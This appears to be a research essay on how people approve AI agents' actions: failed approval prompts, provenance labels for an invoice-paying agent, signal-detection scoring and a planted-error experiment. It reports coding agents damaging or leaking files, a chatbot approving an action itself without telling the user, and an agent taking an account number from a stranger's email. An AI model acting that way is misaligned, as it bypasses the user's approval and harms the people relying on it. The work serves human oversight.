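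For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or having flaws that could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't contained enough information. A few reports fell into both groups. The reports came from public posts and vulnerability records, so they can't show how often approvals fail.

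Most of the uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect. In one example, the user asks Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displays a dense shell script. The user can approve it and tell Codex not to ask again about that type of edit. Another prompt might show only "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A call such as pay(Harrow Print, €1,840, account 2207) is much clearer. A request to send a file to an auditor is closer to the coding examples, because the call doesn't show what the file contains.

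Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a temporary layer so that the user can inspect their actual effects before accepting them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and the remaining changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to review. A finance system can similarly hold a payment in a queue, but a reviewer who inspects the queued payment sees only its payee, amount and account, not how the agent arrived at them.

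Current products differ in whether they ask users to approve actions. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no such settings. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" option but sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, as when it created an email draft. If an approval record didn't show whether the user or the model approved each action, a reader could mistake the model's decision for the user's.

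None of these prompts seems designed to show where a value came from. In a wider survey of 21 products as of April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. None labelled each data source for users by how far to trust it, although eight of the academic papers reviewed had proposed this. Wang, Li and Tian think such labels demand too much of users, who would have to reason about information flow in unfamiliar terms. "Account: from supplier record" should be easier to understand than a security label, but that is an untested guess.

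The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it operates. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires measuring which input influenced a decision. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

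### Showing approvers where the arguments came from

No published experiment appears to have shown human approvers the measured origin of a proposed action's arguments and then counted their correct and incorrect decisions. Two pieces of work come close in different ways.

*ToolFence* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, labels each argument with its origin, but it shows the labels to a language model that judges the call. The label is "user" if the value appears word for word in the user's request, the tool's name if the value came from a tool's output, and "model" if the agent produced it. The judging model treats a "user" label as strong support for the call. For the October payment, Harrow Print would be labeled "user", while the amount and the account would be labeled with tool names. The labels show where a value appears but don't establish which inputs the agent relied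 on.

The user study by Hossain and colleagues has human approvers but varies something else. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, using one of four interfaces:

| Interface | Call's arguments | Policy | Earlier steps | Cumulative consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | no | no | no | no |
| Action details | yes | no | no | no |
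| Chronological log | yes | yes | in time order | no |
| Linked view | yes | yes | linked | yes |

The last two interfaces contain the same facts, so comparing them tests whether connecting earlier steps to their combined consequences helps more than listing them in order. This suits the case of the auditor's file, where each step looks acceptable until it is considered together with the others. The study includes legitimate requests as well as unsafe ones, so it can detect a display that makes people reject too many legitimate requests. But no pair of interfaces differs only in whether the approver sees the origin of each argument. A test for Harrow Print would need two screens that both show account 2207 and the company's rule, with only one also showing that the account number changed when an investigator changed the invoice.

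## Testing a provenance display on approvers

Suppose the company has built a provenance display for its invoice agent and wants to know whether approvers decide better with it. For the October payment, the screen quotes the user's request, shows the exact call and lists where each part came from:

| Part | Value | Origin | Link | Authority? | Different value in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
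| Decision to pay | pay | User's request | Declared: the agent gave this reason | Yes | – |
| Payee | Harrow Print | User's request | Recorded: the software copied the name | Yes | – |
| Amount | €1,840 | October invoice | Inferred: changing the invoice changed the amount in 29 of 30 reruns | Yes | – |
| Account | 2207 | Supplier record | Inferred: changing the record changed the account in 27 of 30 reruns | Yes | Old note (9913), unknown sender's email (5530) |

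The rerun counts are invented. The payee has a recorded link only because the software fills in that field itself. The last column lists the conflicting sources that the agent set aside.

Selecting an origin should open the relevant line of the source in the same window. Hossain and colleagues also advise marking gaps in the evidence. If nobody has tested the amount, its cell should read "not tested".

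### Why accuracy is the wrong score

The test needs to measure the share of wrong proposals that approvers reject, the share of right ones they approve, the time they take per decision, and their confidence when they decide wrongly. The first two measure overreliance and underreliance, respectively.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, 16 of which reported accuracy instead. Some also counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, or kept a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. These two measures require people to decide before they see the advice, but an approver usually has no account number in mind before seeing the call.

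If 5 percent of proposals are wrong, someone who approves everything is 95 percent accurate. The table compares that person with three invented approvers, each deciding on 2,000 payments.

| Approver | Wrong payments rejected (of 100) | Right payments approved (of 1,900) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 1,900 | 95.0% | – | – |
| No display | 60 | 1,805 | 93.3% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
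| Display improves judgment | 75 | 1,805 | 94.0% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Display only adds caution | 75 | 1,691 | 88.3% | 1.90 | 0.28 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose for studying how people catch AI errors. If *H* is the share of wrong payments rejected and *F* the share of right payments rejected, then

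d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well someone tells wrong payments from right ones, and is 0 if they reject both equally often. *Bias*, c, falls as someone becomes readier to reject. The two approvers with the display catch the same number of wrong payments, but only one has a higher d′. The other rejects 114 more right payments than the approver without the display.

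How cautious an approver should be depends on costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. Counting only the costs of errors, an approver should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a wrong payment as for a right one, where

β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error).

If a missed error loses €1,840 and a false rejection costs €20 of staff time, β is 19 × 20/1,840, or about 0.2. The approver should then reject unless the evidence favours the payment by at least about five to one. If a false rejection costs €200, β is about 2, and the approver should reject only when the evidence favours an error by at least about two to one.

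Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval screens shows why both numbers are useful. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. The d′ and c values below are calculated from counts pooled across participants, so they don't account for individual differences.

| Screen | Unsafe requests rejected | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
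| Action details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Linked view | 75.8% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

When screens showed more information, people were better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but they also rejected proposals more readily, so some of the additional bad proposals they caught were probably due to caution. The linked view took 17 seconds longer per invoice than the conventional prompt, which adds about 11 minutes a day for someone who approves 40 invoices.

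A display can also bias people toward one answer without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. AI recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or sensitivity, but people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as reviewers caught nearly all the planted errors, however much detail they saw about the checks behind an answer. But as the detail increased, the most affected model went from rejecting 58 percent of correct answers to 96 percent. People may react differently, but a test that counted only caught errors would miss this kind of harm.

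The simplest measure of confidence is the average rating approvers give to decisions that turn out wrong. If a display helps them miss fewer errors but makes them surer of their decision when they do miss one, they will be less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

### Four groups

The company assigns approvers to four groups at random. Everyone sees the exact call and the account rule, and can open the same documents. The groups differ in what else the screen shows, as in this wrong payment to 5530, where the agent took the number from the stranger's email:

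| Group | What the screen adds |
| --- | --- |
| Action only | Nothing |
| Stated reason | The agent's explanation: "I used the supplier's current account" |
| True provenance | "Account: email from unknown sender. Authority: no" |
| False provenance | "Account: supplier record. Authority: yes" |

Comparing the stated-reason group with the action-only group shows how the agent's own explanation affects decisions. Comparing the true-provenance group with the stated-reason group shows whether tracing adds anything to that explanation, which takes almost no effort to produce. Comparing the true-provenance group with the action-only group shows only the display's total effect, which includes the effects of having more to read and seeing a screen that looks thorough.

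The true and false displays have the same layout and length, so a difference between those groups must come from what the displays say. Suppose 60 percent of people catch the error with the action only. The other groups might then catch these percentages, depending on how people use the display:

| How approvers use the display | True provenance | False provenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the source and compare | 75 | 75 |
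| Believe the label | 75 | 30 |
| Ignore it | 60 | 60 |

The company needs the false-provenance group to tell whether approvers check carefully or just believe the label. An approver who opens the supplier record will find 2207 there and reject the payment to 5530 regardless of the label, while one who merely feels reassured will approve it.

Believing the label is reasonable if it is nearly always right. The false-provenance group also shows how many wrong payments approvers catch when it isn't. If the tracing software labels 90 percent of wrong payments correctly, approvers who believe it will catch 75 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, or about 70 percent overall.

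Controls like this are uncommon. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies compare explanations with placebos that carry no useful information. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, used a placebo and found that explanations raised confidence because text was present, whatever it said, but its judges were language models. Ding and colleagues took their random citations from other participants' questions, so anyone who checked them could easily notice the mismatch. A false origin for an account number has to be plausible. Researchers also have to use it only in a simulation and tell participants afterwards that some labels were false.

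### Planting errors of known kinds

The company needs to know which proposals are wrong, so it plants the errors itself:

- account 5530, taken from the stranger's email;
- account 9913, taken from the old note;
- an amount of €1,480, misread from the invoice;
- a second payment of an invoice that the company has already paid;
- a forged account number in the supplier record itself.

Results should be reported separately for each kind. The display should help most with the email and the note. It may do harm with the forged record, because an accurate label would show an authorized origin. Taking 2207 from the invoice breaks the company's rule but pays the right account, so the company should score that case separately and decide beforehand whether approvers ought to reject it. Some correct payments should also have a harmless email from a stranger among their inputs, to test whether approvers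 reject them out of alarm.

For a first test, researchers should write the provenance by hand. Yan similarly fixed and checked the category of every action in advance, so that software classification errors couldn't affect the comparison between groups. Participants should be people who approve payments for a living, since 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices.

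### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in caught errors from 60 to 75 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The number of independent wrong proposals needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.75 and *p* is their average, 0.675. This gives 152.

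If 5 percent of real proposals are wrong, collecting 152 wrong ones per group takes about 3,040 decisions, or 12,160 for all four groups. One person approving 40 invoices a day would need 76 working days to supply a single group. Someone would also have to identify which payments were wrong, including those that everybody missed. Planting the errors avoids both the long wait and the need to search for them afterward.

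Decisions by one person aren't independent, because a careful approver tends to be careful every time. If each person sees *m* wrong proposals and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the required number of wrong proposals grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With eight wrong proposals each and a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess until a pilot study measures it, the factor is 2.4. The test then needs 365 wrong proposals per group, which takes 46 people per group.

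The company also needs enough right proposals to show that the display doesn't cause many false rejections. If people approve 95 percent of them with or without it, ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points takes about 235 independent right proposals per group, using a one-sided 5 percent test with the same 80 percent power. With 32 right proposals per person and the same correlation, the factor is 7.2, so the company needs 53 people per group, or 212 in total.

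Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen and 120 unsafe requests. Detecting the 8-point gap they saw between the log and the linked view would take about 458 independent unsafe requests per screen. With their smaller sample, the adjusted estimate of 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals had a wide 95 percent interval, from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

The analysis should estimate d′ for the whole group, using a model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, because individual values are unreliable with so few errors. A score of 0 or 100 percent makes z infinite, so a standard correction adds half a case to each count. With 8 wrong and 32 right proposals, someone who approves everything gets a corrected d′ of 0.57, even though they haven't distinguished right proposals from wrong ones.

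### How planted errors change vigilance

Eight wrong payments in 40 is a far higher rate than approvers see at work, and people are more willing to report something when they expect to find it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from studies of visual search, such as finding weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (Hedges' *g* of −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high.

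The same thing happens to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than when cancers were common.

The test's catch rate will therefore probably be too high, but the difference in d′ is more likely to carry over to daily work. Suppose approvers are so much less suspicious in daily work that they reject 1 percent of correct payments instead of 5. With the d′ values from the invented example, they would catch 33 percent of wrong payments without the display, down from 60, and 50 percent with it, down from 75.

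Payments may not follow this pattern exactly. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each trial whether they had been right, and approvers rarely get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, people instead began to classify more cases as the rare kind. The company can check by running a smaller version of the test with fewer planted errors.

Planting errors can also train people. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra trials with known targets into a search for two letters. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for the letter that the extra trials usually contained, and from 66.9 to 69.9 percent for the other letter, though the second rise could be chance. Approvers who see many forged emails may get better at catching forged emails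 and little else. The company should hold back one kind of error until the end of the test and give no feedback before then.

Airports plant errors as a permanent part of screening. Their software adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was fake. If the company did this with payments, its software would have to stop every planted payment that an approver let through.

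### Testing again after weeks of use

People have a reason to stop checking a display that is nearly always right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) followed doctors through 30 diagnoses with an AI assistant and asked after each one how much they trusted the assistant. The doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. One session with a new display can't show how much approvers will trust it after a thousand correct payments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found little research on how reliance develops over time.

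The company could therefore give the true display to a new set of approvers for eight weeks of ordinary work. Half of them would take a simulated test at the start, which would include wrong payments with falsely labelled origins. The other half would take it only at the end, so that the test could not teach them to distrust the labels while they worked. If the first group caught 70 percent of the falsely labelled payments and the second group caught 40 percent, people would have begun to rely on the label instead of opening the record. The two groups might still do equally well on correctly labelled payments.
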